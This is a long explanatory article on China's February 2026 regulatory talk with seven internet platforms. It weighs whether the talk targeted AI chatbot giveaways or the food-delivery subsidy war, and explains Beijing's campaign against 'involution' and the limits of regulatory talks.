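# China's February 2026 warning to Alibaba, Baidu and other platforms, and the AI price wars

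## The meeting of 13 February 2026 and what the regulator said

On 13 February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's national regulator for competition, pricing conduct and consumer protection, summoned seven internet companies to a regulatory talk. Chinese authorities use such talks (*yuetan*) to warn or instruct companies without finding them guilty or fining them. SAMR told the seven to keep their promotions within the law and to end involution-style competition, Beijing's term for rivalry in which firms spend ever more or charge ever less and none of them gains. SAMR published a short statement about the talk the next day.

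Chinese New Year fell four days after the talk. Chinese apps compete for users over the holiday by giving out digital red envelopes, based on the traditional gift of money, and in 2026 several of the biggest campaigns promoted AI chatbots. The talk has since been interpreted as a warning about AI price wars, though its timing supports that interpretation better than SAMR's own words do.

The analyst George Chen, speaking in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026), likened the chatbot giveaways to the promotions Alibaba and Tencent used to compete over payment apps a decade earlier. In February 2025 the online retailer JD.com launched a food delivery app to compete with the two incumbents, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, and, according to Zhang and Song, spent heavily on subsidies for consumers. The discounting was still going on a year later, so two subsidy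 wars, one over chatbots and one over food delivery, were under way on the day of the meeting. Every company that SAMR summoned was involved in at least one of them.

| Company named by SAMR | What it does | Chatbot it was promoting with gifts | In the food-delivery war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen | Yes |
| Douyin | Short-video app owned by ByteDance; the Chinese version of TikTok | Doubao | – |
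| Baidu | Search engine | Ernie | – |
| Tencent | Games and the messaging app WeChat | Yuanbao | – |
| JD.com | Online retail, with food delivery since 2025 | – | Yes |
| Meituan | Food delivery and other local services | – | Yes |
| Taobao Flash Sale | Alibaba's rapid-delivery arm | – | Yes |

The seven names belong to six corporate groups, because Alibaba owns Taobao Flash Sale. English-language reports also call that service Taobao Shangou or Taobao Instant Commerce. It has absorbed the Ele.me brand.

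### The statement

Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026) contains an English translation of SAMR's one-paragraph statement. SAMR required the companies to comply strictly with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Price Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law and the E-commerce Law. Together, these laws cover tactics against rivals, price setting, the treatment of shoppers and the duties of online sellers and marketplaces. SAMR also urged the companies to fulfil their "main responsibilities", which in practice means policing their own conduct and campaigns, and to standardise their promotions further. It reminded them to eliminate all forms of involution-style competition and to maintain a fair market together, for the sake of innovation and the healthy development of the platform economy.

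At least in translation, SAMR used weaker verbs for its vaguer demands. It *required* the companies to obey laws that already bound them, but only *reminded* them about involution, which it did not define. It did not accuse any of the seven companies of a breach, set a deadline, limit subsidies, set minimum prices or specify which promotions it meant. SAMR's paragraph does not mention artificial intelligence, chatbots, red envelopes or free features.

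The phrase "rational competition" does not appear in SAMR's February announcement either. It is the official term for what Beijing wants, which is for firms to compete on quality, technology and service instead of by selling at a loss. SAMR used it seven months earlier, when it met with fewer companies. Feng, in *China’s top market regulator summons Alibaba, Meituan, JD.com over delivery price war*, quotes the announcement of a July 2025 talk with the three food-delivery rivals, which SAMR held to "further regulate promotion behaviours, encourage rational competition" and build a healthier market for everyone involved. If an account of the February talk uses the phrase, it was probably carried over from July.

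English-language coverage added other terms. The Malaysian newspaper Sarawak Tribune, in *China's market watchdog summons 7 platform companies over unfair competition* (2026), printed the state news agency's English report that the companies must curb "disorderly competition". Cheng (2026), writing for the state-run China Daily in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*, uses "cutthroat" and explains it as rivalry that erodes margins without producing meaningful innovation. That explanation and the word "aggressive" are the newspaper's. SAMR asked for standardised promotions, which is a milder and less specific request.

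The topic of below-cost pricing also comes from a separate document, a set of antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms that SAMR released at about the same time as the meeting. *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026), the fullest independent account, mentions below-cost pricing in its subheading and dates the guidelines' release to 14 February. Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies* dates it to the day of the meeting.

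### Three practices that go by the name of "AI price war"

Whether SAMR was warning against AI price wars depends partly on how the term is defined. Journalists use it for three practices, which differ in who benefits and what the seller gives up.

One is paying people to use a chatbot. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed by Michigan Public, was a loyal user of Doubao when Alibaba offered free milk tea to anyone who ordered it through Qwen. He got his tea and went back to Doubao. Besides gaining downloads, Alibaba hoped to get people used to letting a chatbot buy things for them. The free tea was a user subsidy, meaning cash, vouchers or discounts that a company funds with its own money to win or keep users. Since the chatbot is already free, the subsidy in effect makes its price negative.

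Another is giving the AI service itself away. In May 2024, Baidu was charging 59.90 yuan ($8.32) a month for the best version of its Ernie chatbot, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2025 it announced that it would make Ernie free for everyone except business customers, which might intensify a price war in the industry, according to Fortune (2025). The company gives up subscription income, though perhaps not much in China. Oman Observer's *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), a Reuters commentary, quotes a Tencent executive warning that it is "very hard" to get Chinese users to pay.

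The price wars also involve cuts in token prices, which most chatbot users never see. AI models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to a model bill by the token. Semafor reports that at one point in the New Year festivities ByteDance processed 63.3 billion tokens in a minute, equivalent to about 47 billion English words, or roughly three words for every four tokens.

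Most buyers of tokens are developers and other businesses. For example, a travel agency that wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions can use one owned by Alibaba instead of building its own. The agency's software sends each question to the model and receives the answer through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program call another company's model. Alibaba charges for tokens, usually in yuan per million, with one price for those the model reads (input) and another, normally higher, for those it writes (output).

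Suppose, with invented figures, that input costs 1 yuan per million tokens and output costs 4 yuan per million. A question of 2,000 tokens, including its background material, costs 0.002 yuan, and an answer of 500 tokens costs the same. A million such exchanges cost the agency 4,000 yuan. If a competitor of Alibaba's charges half as much for both input and output, the bill falls to 2,000 yuan.

Chinese model makers have repeatedly cut token prices, and the talk did not stop them. Four months later, *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) described a price war that was still deepening. The analysts in that report expected further cuts because the models were becoming more similar in ability and cheaper to run. Lower running costs make token price cuts different from free tea, because a seller whose costs have fallen can charge less and still earn a margin. Free tea is an expense that the company has to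 recover later from users who may not stay.

If SAMR was targeting AI at all, it was targeting the gifts that companies gave people for trying their chatbots. Its statement is about "platform promotional activities", and those gifts are plainly promotions. A chatbot that is free all year looks more like a business model than a promotion. Cuts to API list prices fit the statement even less, since the buyers are mostly businesses, not the shoppers a consumer protection law exists to protect. The seven companies invited to the meeting also did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two prominent start-ups that sell access to their models. SAMR would have had good reason to invite them if it wanted to stop token price cuts.

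### Whether AI was the target

The timing is the best evidence that it was. Baidu opened its campaign in late January, Tencent and Alibaba followed in the first week of February, and ByteDance announced its own on 10 February, when Caixin (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, was already describing a costly war for the consumer AI market. SAMR summoned all four companies three days later. Two days before the talk, a Reuters commentary in the Oman Observer had already described the AI freebies as part of a series of expensive price wars and said the food delivery war had prompted regulators to step in.

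Baidu's presence is hard to explain under other readings, because it runs no food-delivery service. Bao, who does not mention AI, describes the talk as the third and most sweeping intervention on fair competition in a year, one that extended SAMR's scrutiny from food delivery to e-commerce and social media. That description fits Tencent and Douyin well enough, but it fits a search company less well. In June 2026, Beijing's city regulator called in five platforms over irregularities in their shopping promotions, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). The five included Pinduoduo, a large discount retailer, and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu, but not Baidu or Tencent. The contrast proves little by itself, since a city office preparing for a summer sale is not SAMR, but it suggests that a regulator concerned with shopping discounts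 would not naturally summon Baidu.

Other evidence points to the food-delivery war, which had worried Beijing for much longer and cost far more. In July 2025 Taobao Flash Sale alone announced a yearlong subsidy plan of 50 billion yuan, Global Neighbours' *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War* reports. That is about eleven times the 4.5 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together set aside for their AI campaigns, according to the Asia Society's figures, although the AI money was meant to last only for the holiday season. On 9 January 2026, five weeks before the talk, SAMR announced that the State Council's office for antitrust and unfair competition had opened an inquiry into food delivery. The official quoted in NetEase's *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖,集体表态* complained that contests over subsidies and prices were aggravating "involution-style" competition, the term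 SAMR would use in February. All three businesses named in that headline, Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD.com's delivery service, were represented at the February talk. It is also hard to see why SAMR would list Taobao Flash Sale separately from its parent if it had chatbots in mind.

The wording of the two SAMR announcements is mixed evidence on whether the February meeting went beyond takeaway meals. The February call to standardise promotions further nearly repeats the formula that SAMR used with the delivery companies in July 2025. But in July, by Feng's account, SAMR invoked the laws on e-commerce, unfair competition and food safety, while in February it dropped food safety and added prices and consumer rights. That change is what one would expect if the meeting had a wider scope, though it does not show what else the meeting covered.

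Later events give little support to the interpretation that the warning was about AI. ByteDance went ahead with its Doubao promotion at the televised New Year gala, three days after the meeting and in partnership with state television. The broadcaster could hardly have reworked its biggest programme of the year over a weekend, but the episode does not look like official disapproval of AI giveaways. Regulators in Beijing summoned twelve platforms in March, and Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) lists interference with merchants' business decisions, unreasonable rules and false advertising as the faults, none of which concerned AI.

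People now repeat the claim that the meeting was about AI promotions with confidence partly because some summaries dropped a qualification. CMS's *China regulatory update* says the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red envelopes, but its heading for the same item says SAMR summoned platforms "for" those promotions, and its conclusion bases legal advice on that link. The digest accompanying Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, also says the subsidy campaigns "drew regulatory scrutiny". SAMR made no such connection in its statement.

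AI promotions and food delivery promotions overlapped. In the summer of 2025, Taobao Flash Sale gave out coupons that covered milk tea. In February 2026, Alibaba again paid for milk tea, but only if people ordered it through Qwen, and orders overwhelmed some shops. An official worried about subsidised drinks could object to the Qwen campaign without deciding whether it belonged to the delivery war or the AI war. SAMR most likely issued a general warning about promotions, mainly because earlier warnings had failed to stop the delivery war, and widened the meeting to include companies whose chatbot giveaways were about to peak. The reason for including these companies is an inference, based largely on Baidu's presence.

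## What Beijing means by involution

The Chinese word for involution, *neijuan*, means "rolling inward". The term passed from anthropology into internet slang and then into economic policy, and its meaning changed along the way. According to Thornton's *Punching Down* (2025), the American anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser used "involution" for cultural forms that grow ever more intricate, such as Gothic architecture and Maori carving. Clifford Geertz made the term famous with *Agricultural Involution* (1963), on wet-rice farming in colonial Indonesia. Farmers there put more and more labour into the same paddies, which raised the harvest per hectare but not per head. In 1985 the historian Philip Huang described something similar in north China, where extra work on a poor family's plot often yielded less than the market wage.

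Those farmers were short of land, not trying to outdo each other. The word came to imply rivalry when young Chinese began using it, from about 2018 by Thornton's account, for exhausting competition at work and in school that brought them little reward. Kennedy (2025), in *Involution and Industry Self-Discipline*, dates this use to 2020, when the anthropologist Xiang Biao described involution in an interview as an endless cycle of self-flagellation. Critics soon applied the word to firms as well, to phone makers and couriers in 2021 and to makers of solar panels and electric cars in 2023.

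Chinese carmakers have disagreed about whether involution is harmful. At a car industry forum in Shanghai in 2024, Li Yunfei of BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, argued that involution made Chinese cars better, citing a 250% rise in research spending over four years. The next speaker, Yang Xueliang of the rival carmaker Geely, compared involution to drinking poison to quench one's thirst.

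### How the word became policy

The Communist Party's leadership soon took Geely's side. On 30 July 2024 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for industry self-discipline "to prevent vicious 'involution' competition", as translated in Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for 2nd half of 2024* (2024). In the same passage it called for smoother closure of outdated and inefficient production capacity, which suggests it was thinking of factories rather than apps.

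That December the Party's annual economic conference went beyond self-discipline and called for "comprehensive rectification" of how local governments and firms behave. In March 2025 the Chinese government (2025) promised in its annual work report to "take comprehensive steps to address rat race competition". According to the South China Morning Post, this was the first time the term had appeared in such a report. "Rat race competition" is the official English translation, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Turning competition from cutthroat to constructive*. In March 2026, the month after SAMR's talk with the platforms, the Chinese government's *2026 Government Work Report* (2026) strengthened the wording from "comprehensive" to "thoroughly" and listed production regulation, standards, enforcement of pricing law and quality supervision as the tools.

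Thornton suspects that the campaign serves partly to shift blame away from the central government. Beijing faults firms and local governments, but she cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that the central government had paid for 90% of car-purchase subsidies. In *China's Economic Involution*, Chen also traces the problem to the political system, arguing that growth targets and pressure to reduce debt push local governments to invest in the industries that the state favours, which then produce too much at too little profit.

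### The official definition

The closest thing to an official definition appeared in Qiushi, the Party's flagship journal, where Ju (2025) describes involution-style competition as vicious rivalry in which participants keep adding effort and resources to hold or win a limited market, yet overall revenue does not grow. Thornton's translation of an earlier article in the same series refers to "no overall benefit" rather than a lack of revenue growth. That wording is probably better, because a price war can raise an industry's revenue while wiping out its profit.

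Either way, the definition depends on the outcome, so it is hard to apply during a price war. Ju gives no measure of how much competition is too much. The article even credits intense domestic competition with helping China achieve breakthroughs in several fields, including artificial intelligence.

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, presented involution more narrowly. At a press conference on 23 June 2025, it described involution-style competition as a main target of its revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, according to Slaughter and May (2025). The law firm explains the term as excessive, self-defeating discounting to gain visibility and market share, and cites the law's new ban on platforms forcing merchants to sell below cost as an example. Curbing involution is a purpose of the law, but the firm's list of the main offences and fines includes no offence by that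 name, which may be why SAMR could only "remind" the seven companies about it in February 2026.

Several features recur in official and academic descriptions of involution. Firms sell at a loss or close to it. They copy each other until their products barely differ and they can compete only on price. No firm keeps an advantage for long, and quality falls because firms cut spending on it. Ju illustrates the last two with Chinese motorcycle makers, who undercut each other in Southeast Asia more than twenty years ago, let quality slip and then lost most of the market. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Main Characteristics, Formation Mechanisms, and Solutions for China's "Involutionary" Competition*, add idle capacity and volatile profits.

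Falling quality is the least certain of these features. In *The Causes and Governance of "Involution"* (2025), the Peking University economist Wang Hao finds only scattered evidence of it and cites theoretical work in which tougher competition leads firms to improve their products.

Most of the standard examples come from manufacturing, but the term also covers internet companies. Ju complains of platforms whose excessive subsidies shift the pressure onto merchants. *Anti-Involution and Antitrust* (Wang and Gu, 2026) mentions internet platforms that burn cash to buy market share in the same sentence as the price war in electric cars.

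### How two firms can both lose

A small example with invented figures shows why firms might keep doing something that hurts all of them. Two carmakers together sell a million near-identical cars a year at 150,000 yuan each. Parts and labour cost 100,000 yuan per car, and each firm also spends 22 billion yuan a year on factories, offices and advertising, however many cars it sells. Either firm can cut its price by 10,000 yuan. If only one does, it wins four out of five buyers, but if both do, they split the market evenly, as before.

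| Yearly profit in billions of yuan (A, B) | B holds its price | B discounts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its price** | 3, 3 | −12, 10 |
| **A discounts** | 10, −12 | −2, −2 |

If B holds its price, A earns 10 billion by discounting and 3 billion by holding. If B discounts, A loses 2 billion by discounting and 12 billion by holding. A does better by discounting in both cases, and so does B, so both discount and each loses 2 billion instead of earning 3 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

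The two firms are 10 billion yuan worse off between them, but their customers have saved the same amount, 10,000 yuan on each of a million cars. Discounting alone therefore does not make involution the "negative-sum game" that Zhou calls it. Society loses only if there is some other harm, such as firms cutting research or making worse cars.

Wang Hao's paper adds a reason why Chinese firms might fall into the trap more deeply than others. Local governments favour the leading firms in an industry, so an entrepreneur gains from a rival's decline as well as from profit. In Wang's model, each of two firms maximises its own profit minus *t* times its rival's, where *t* runs from 0 (no interest in the rival) to 1. Both make the same product at a cost of *c* per unit, and the market price is *A* minus their combined output. Each firm then produces (*A* − *c*)/(3 − *t*), and the price is ((1 − *t*)*A*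 + 2*c*)/(3 − *t*). With *A* = 100 and *c* = 40, the price is 60 if *t* is 0, 52 if *t* is 0.5, and 40, equal to the unit cost, if *t* is 1.

Firms with fixed costs cannot survive at that last price. If the weaker firm in the same example has fixed costs of 200, it stays out of the market once *t* passes about 0.7. The other firm then has a monopoly and charges 70. Below that threshold, buyers gain more than the firms lose. Wang concludes that mild involution can benefit society as a whole, but severe involution can harm it.

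### What involution is not

In ordinary price competition, a firm that cuts its production costs lowers its price and wins customers, and weaker rivals catch up or close. Under involution, prices fall faster than costs, and the weaker firms stay in the market. Standard theory predicts that firms expecting losses will leave, so a long price war requires something that keeps them in business. Kennedy points to easy funding from local governments and to a bankruptcy law that creditors and firms seldom use.

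Predatory pricing is different because one firm accepts losses now, expecting to drive out its rivals and raise prices later. Neither firm in the table above has such a plan, and each discounts even if it expects neither to win. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Some critics accuse BYD of wanting to push out as many competitors as possible, and in Wang's model involution can end in a monopoly that nobody planned.

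Wang also distinguishes involution from two kinds of low pricing common in young industries. A firm may sell below cost because it learns to produce more cheaply as it produces more, or because customers need time to get used to a new product. Wang suggests that the price wars in Chinese e-commerce, mobile payments and ride-hailing were probably examples of these, and considers them normal business conduct. From outside they look much the same as involution, because the difference is whether later profits make up for the early losses.

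Overcapacity, which means that an industry can make more than it can sell, is a cause of price wars. A solar company that has already built its factory may reasonably keep selling below full cost because it would lose even more by closing. NTU reports estimates that Chinese capacity in 2024 was 149% of world demand for solar panels and 105% for electric cars. Kennedy observes that Chinese officials reject the word "overcapacity" when foreign governments use it, but encourage a debate about involution at home.

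Deflation, a fall in prices across the whole economy, explains much of Beijing's urgency. By July 2025 Chinese producer prices had been falling for 33 months, according to Caixin Global's *Tackling Involution* (2025), and in the first quarter of that year industry used only 74.1% of its capacity. In its 2026 work report the government aimed for consumer price inflation of about 2% and promised to steer general price levels "back into positive territory". Kennedy attributes deflation to price wars in one sector after another. Thornton quotes Wu Ge, chief economist of Changjiang Securities, who sees weak demand after the property slump as the deeper cause. If Wu is right, telling companies to stop discounting does not address that cause.

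### The car price war

SAMR has been most specific about involution in the car industry. BYD cut prices aggressively in early 2024, and its premium brand Fangchengbao took up to 50,000 yuan off some models that July, according to Caixin Global's *Politburo Pledge to Curb Vicious Competition Sparks Hope* (2024). BYD began another round of discounts in May 2025, which the industry ministry condemned, according to Caixin Global's *China Intensifies War on Toxic Competition as Economy Suffers* (2025).

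SAMR's pricing guidelines for the car industry took effect on 11 February 2026 (Mok, *Guidelines for Price Act Compliance in the Automotive Industry*, 2026). SAMR published them the next day, one day before it called in the platforms. Press reports described a flat ban on below-cost sales. The Nation (Thailand), for example, reported that SAMR had ordered carmakers not to sell below "total cost" (*China bans below-cost car sales to curb price war*, 2026).

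SAMR's guidelines are more qualified than that. Under Article 10, carmakers face a "major legal risk" if they sell below production cost *in order to squeeze out competitors or monopolise the market*, but the lawful clearance of surplus stock is exempt. Cost means manufacturing cost plus administrative, financing and sales expenses, and the real price takes account of discounts, subsidies, barter and extra goods. For dealers, cost means what they paid for the car. The guidelines set no fines of their own and do not use the word "involution".

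Total cost is a stricter standard than the one typically used under China's antitrust law. According to HSF Kramer (2025), officials enforcing that law typically check whether a dominant firm's price is below average *variable* cost, the part that rises with each unit made. When both carmakers in the example discount, each sells half a million cars at 140,000 yuan. That price is far above the variable cost of 100,000 yuan but below the total cost of 144,000 yuan, which includes each car's share of the 22 billion yuan in fixed costs.

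The yardstick can also identify the wrong firm. If only A discounts, it spreads its fixed costs over 800,000 cars, and its total cost drops to 127,500 yuan per car, well below its price. B keeps its price at 150,000 yuan but sells only 200,000 cars, at a total cost of 210,000 yuan each, so it is selling below cost even though it refused to join the price war.

The condition about intent exempts B, which is not trying to drive anyone out, but it also exempts a carmaker that discounts only because its rivals do. Involution consists of that kind of defensive discounting. SAMR has in effect tried to address it with a rule against predatory pricing, a different problem, using a broad measure of cost.

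Two figures often cited in accounts of the guidelines don't measure the damage from involution very well. The first is the fall in passenger car sales, which were 19.5% lower in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers. *China rushes to stem price war in autos* (Chan, 2026) reports that analysts blamed buyers' lack of money, a cut in tax exemptions for electric cars and doubts about trade-in subsidies. Price cuts would normally increase sales. The second is an estimate by Li Yanwei, a member of the China Automobile Dealers Association, that the price war cost the industry 471 billion yuan ($68 billion) in output value over three years. But output value is different from profit, and when a car sells for 10,000 yuan less, output value falls by 10,000 yuan while the buyer keeps that money.

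Even the car industry only partly fits the definition. Zhou writes that profit margins fell to 4.3% in 2024 and many firms cut research spending, but the industry as a whole still made a profit. BYD, which did so much of the discounting, increased its profit by 10.6% in the first quarter of that year. Chinese passenger car exports were 49% higher in January 2026 than a year before, which would be surprising if the industry were ruining its products.

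An AI price war would count as involution only if the companies were losing money on their gifts and cheap tokens, not just passing on lower costs, and if their chatbots and models were so alike that customers chose by price. It would also matter whether users who come for a free milk tea stay afterwards, since a gift that creates a lasting habit may pay for itself. Another consideration is whether any one company can expect to outlast the others and then charge more. It is also unclear whether the discounting is taking money from research or is part of the fierce competition that Ju credits with China's progress in AI.

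## What a regulatory talk can and cannot do

Involution is not an offence in Chinese law, so officials have fought it mostly with regulatory talks. These talks have a legal basis. When the antitrust authority suspects a company of breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 55 lets it summon the company's legal representative (the person registered to act on its behalf) or another person in charge, and require the company to propose improvements. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law added a similar power in October 2025. CMS explains that Article 18 lets officials call in the responsible person, demand an explanation and ask for corrective measures.

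A third basis, new rules on platform pricing that also cover subsidies, took effect on 10 April 2026, too late for the February talk. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), the rules allow SAMR, the state planning agency and the internet regulator to issue reminders and warnings and to hold talks. A company is not penalised for a minor violation if it corrects it promptly and causes no harm.

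In February SAMR listed the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, but not the Anti-Monopoly Law, among the laws the seven companies had to obey. Article 18 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law is therefore the more likely basis for that talk, although it applies to suspected violations and SAMR did not name any.

In antitrust cases, a talk comes after a reminder letter and before an investigation, under a November 2023 notice from SAMR and the State Council's antitrust office. The table also lists guidance, which is not part of that sequence.

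| Step | When officials use it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | They want an industry to understand or prepare for a rule | Nothing specific |
| Reminder letter | They see a risk of a violation | Report in writing on what it has done about it |
| Regulatory talk | They suspect a violation, the company ignored a reminder, or they see some other need | Propose improvements in writing by a deadline |
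| Investigation | They have initial evidence of a violation | Let officials search its premises, copy its records and check its bank accounts |
| Penalty | They have established a violation | Stop, give up illegal gains and pay a fine, with a right to appeal |

The steps overlap. The day before the pricing rules took effect, the three agencies announced that they had held a "guidance meeting" with platforms (Zhang, 2026, *China prepares for new online platform price rules*). That month, according to Global Times, they also told platforms to correct pricing faults and stop exaggerating the size of their subsidies, which sounds much like a regulatory talk. The antitrust compliance guidelines that SAMR released around the time of the February talk are more clearly guidance. They use examples to illustrate high-risk conduct, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*.

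### What stands behind a talk

The Anti-Monopoly Law sets no fine for ignoring a talk. Its fine for obstructing an investigation, up to 1% of a year's sales, doesn't apply because a talk is not an investigation. Under the 2023 notice, SAMR may open an investigation if the company misses its deadline, does too little or repeats the conduct, but it first needs initial evidence that the company broke the law. The strength of the threat therefore depends on the case SAMR could bring, and even a very expensive promotion can be legal.

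Companies still take talks seriously because the later steps can lead to large fines. The fine for abusing a dominant market position is 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales, and SAMR can multiply it by two to five in the most serious cases. The same officials supervise food safety, advertising and hotel bookings, so a platform that annoys them over subsidies may worry about its other businesses.

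Two cases from 2026 show what the later steps involve. On 17 April SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan, according to CMS, for failing to check food sellers' licences and allowing "ghost" deliveries from unverified sellers. It fined their legal representatives another 19.7 million yuan. These were not the same seven companies as in February, since CMS's list includes Temu, a sister company of Pinduoduo. SAMR could point to a definite duty in this case, because whether a platform has checked a licence is a matter of fact.

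The other case is Trip.com, China's leading online travel agency. SAMR fined it 5.2 billion yuan ($776 million) over its monopoly in online hotel bookings, China Money Network reported in September. A year earlier, Zhengzhou's market regulator had held a talk with Ctrip, the company's Chinese platform, about unreasonable restrictions on merchants' prices. SAMR opened its antitrust investigation in January 2026.

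That is a poor example of the sequence in the table, despite the resemblance. According to NetEase, Zhengzhou's officials had already established a breach and issued a correction order on 4 September 2025, thirteen days before their talk. They were also a different authority applying different rules. The case shows that a talk does not protect a company from a fine, but it does not show that SAMR fined Trip.com for ignoring one.

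By 20 September, Beijing officials were investigating four more booking platforms, including one Alibaba unit and one Meituan unit, for suspected unfair competition.

### Food delivery, the longest test

SAMR summoned the food-delivery companies repeatedly, so their price war is the best available test of what talks achieve. At the first talk, in May 2025, SAMR and four other government bodies urged Meituan, JD.com and Ele.me to compete in a fair and orderly way. The discounts then grew. On Saturdays in July, Taobao Flash Sale gave out coupons worth up to 188 yuan per user, according to Caixin's timeline. Meituan's daily orders passed 120 million for the first time on the weekend of 5 July and reached 150 million a week later, amid system crashes and late deliveries.

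SAMR summoned the three platforms again on 18 July and issued the general call for rational competition quoted earlier. By then, according to *food delivery platforms urged to regulate excessive subsidies*, the platforms were running "zero-cost" promotions, and a restaurant association in the city of Dalian had warned of a systemic crisis in its industry.

This time the companies responded in public. Cheng (2025) reports in *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting* that on 1 August Meituan promised to disclose its subsidies and not to price far below cost. JD.com said it would win users through "quality, price and service — not by burning cash". Taobao Flash Sale and Ele.me jointly promised to avoid irrational giveaways such as "0-yuan purchases". The pledges Cheng describes set no spending limit, and Meituan's still allows it to price below cost, though not far below.

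These pledges were also weaker than the commitments a company can make during an antitrust investigation. Under Article 53 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, the authority may suspend an investigation if the company commits to specific measures by a deadline. The authority must then monitor the company and resume the investigation if it fails to honor those commitments. A company that breaks a public pledge made after a talk risks little beyond its reputation.

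The carmaker example from the previous section shows why that may not be enough. Discounting earns firm A an extra 7 billion yuan if B holds its price and saves it 10 billion if B discounts, and a promise changes neither figure. For holding to be the better choice in both cases, A's expected fine would have to exceed 10 billion yuan. If A put the chance of a fine at one in five, the fine itself would have to exceed 50 billion. A talk can raise A's estimate of that chance, which is the main way it can influence a firm that cares only about profit. The delivery companies also could not safely agree among themselves to stop discounting, because Article 17 bans price agreements between competitors.

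### What the companies spent

In a June 2026 report on the subsidies, the state broadcaster CCTV added up figures from the three delivery groups' published accounts. Their combined marketing costs rose by 156.8 billion yuan from April to December 2025. CCTV estimated that they lost about 173 billion yuan in profit over the year, as much as the whole industry had earned in five years at its peak.

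Five of those nine months came after the August pledges. The total does not show how spending changed from one talk to the next, and marketing budgets pay for more than takeaway coupons. The average was about 570 million yuan a day. At that rate, the three groups would have spent as much as April's food-safety fines in just over six days, and as much as Trip.com's fine in nine.

Restaurants also paid for much of the discounting that the apps advertised as their own. In March 2026 Beijing's market regulator published the terms of one promotion, in which the platform contributed at least 1 yuan when the merchant put in 6, and at least 2 yuan when the merchant put in 8. In another case, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18. A restaurant owner surnamed Wang told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that a platform had pulled his 28-yuan braised pork meal into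 a group-buying promotion. The meal cost him about 15.80 yuan to make, and he received 9.90. After ten days and roughly 1,000 orders, he had lost more than 5,000 yuan.

### From talks to rules

In January 2026 the matter moved up to the State Council's antitrust office, which opened the inquiry described earlier. SAMR held its general talk with seven platforms in February. On 25 March the state-run Economic Daily argued in an article headed "It's Time to End the Food Delivery Price War" that restaurants' losses were holding back the recovery in consumption Beijing wanted. Trivium China judged in *Beijing pressures platforms to end the food delivery price war* (2026) that SAMR's warnings had been "to no effect" and expected a formal investigation, probably of Alibaba first.

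On 17 June, SAMR published ten draft rules on food-delivery subsidies and invited comments until 17 July. Xinhua reported that the inquiry had found platforms using their capital to seize market share and dragging merchants into the discounts. Xu (2026) reports in *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars* that the draft would bar "long-term, large-scale" subsidies that restrict competition or disrupt the market. Platforms could not sell below cost, force merchants to join a promotion, or make merchants or riders pay for it. They would have to publish the source and size of each subsidy and report afterwards on how it went.

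Officials can check at least part of these demands. They can easily tell whether a platform has published its funding, but a company could argue for a long time about whether a subsidy is "long-term" or "large-scale".

JD.com's delivery service and Taobao Flash Sale quickly declared their firm support, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. They had little to gain from opposing SAMR in public, so their statements don't show what they really thought. The support may still have been sincere, since a firm caught in a ruinous price war can reasonably welcome a limit that also binds its rivals.

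SAMR promised to revise the draft and issue the rules quickly, but it does not appear to have adopted them by early December 2026. The subsidies fell anyway. Meituan cut its marketing spending in the third quarter, and the operating margin of its local commerce business, which includes food delivery, rose from −21% to 7.3%, according to Radar Digital's *Meituan maintains profit as delivery war retreats* (2026). Alibaba and JD.com also lost less on delivery, so the price war had subsided, though both were still losing money on it.

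### A talk with a list of faults

Regulators can be specific in these talks. In May 2026 Beijing's city regulator met more than a dozen platforms and warned them against involution during the "618" shopping festival, which peaks on 18 June. On 11 June it called in five of the biggest and gave each a list of faults.

Several faults concerned promotions advertised as "10 billion yuan" subsidies. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, had not confirmed that it was spending 10 billion yuan of its own money and refused to disclose the real amount or how much merchants contributed. Pinduoduo and JD.com could not document their subsidies. Douyin had not published the rules of its promotions, and Xiaohongshu had left out the odds of winning a prize draw. The regulator ordered all five to review and correct their festival rules immediately. Jiang (2026), in *As 618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce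 giants over price tactics*, writes that actual spending fell short of the advertised amounts, while Global Times reports only a failure to prove those amounts.

JD.com could act on such a list the same afternoon by publishing its figures, and anyone could see whether it had. Nobody could check in the same way whether Baidu had stopped involution after SAMR's February talk. That talk could have been more specific. TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms, targets paid priority purchase claims* (2026), published the day before it, describes another Beijing talk, at which officials told twelve sellers of train tickets to stop suggesting that customers could pay for priority and to remove products suspected of false advertising. Five of the six corporate groups summoned to SAMR's talk were also represented at the one on ticket sales.

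Beijing's officials could be exact in June because they were dealing with disclosure, where the duties are fairly clear. But they did not tell Taobao to subsidise less. If anything, they complained that it might have spent less than it advertised. A platform could correct every fault on the list and go on losing billions. The fines can also be tiny. CMS notes that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law caps fines for false advertising at 2 million yuan, even in serious cases.

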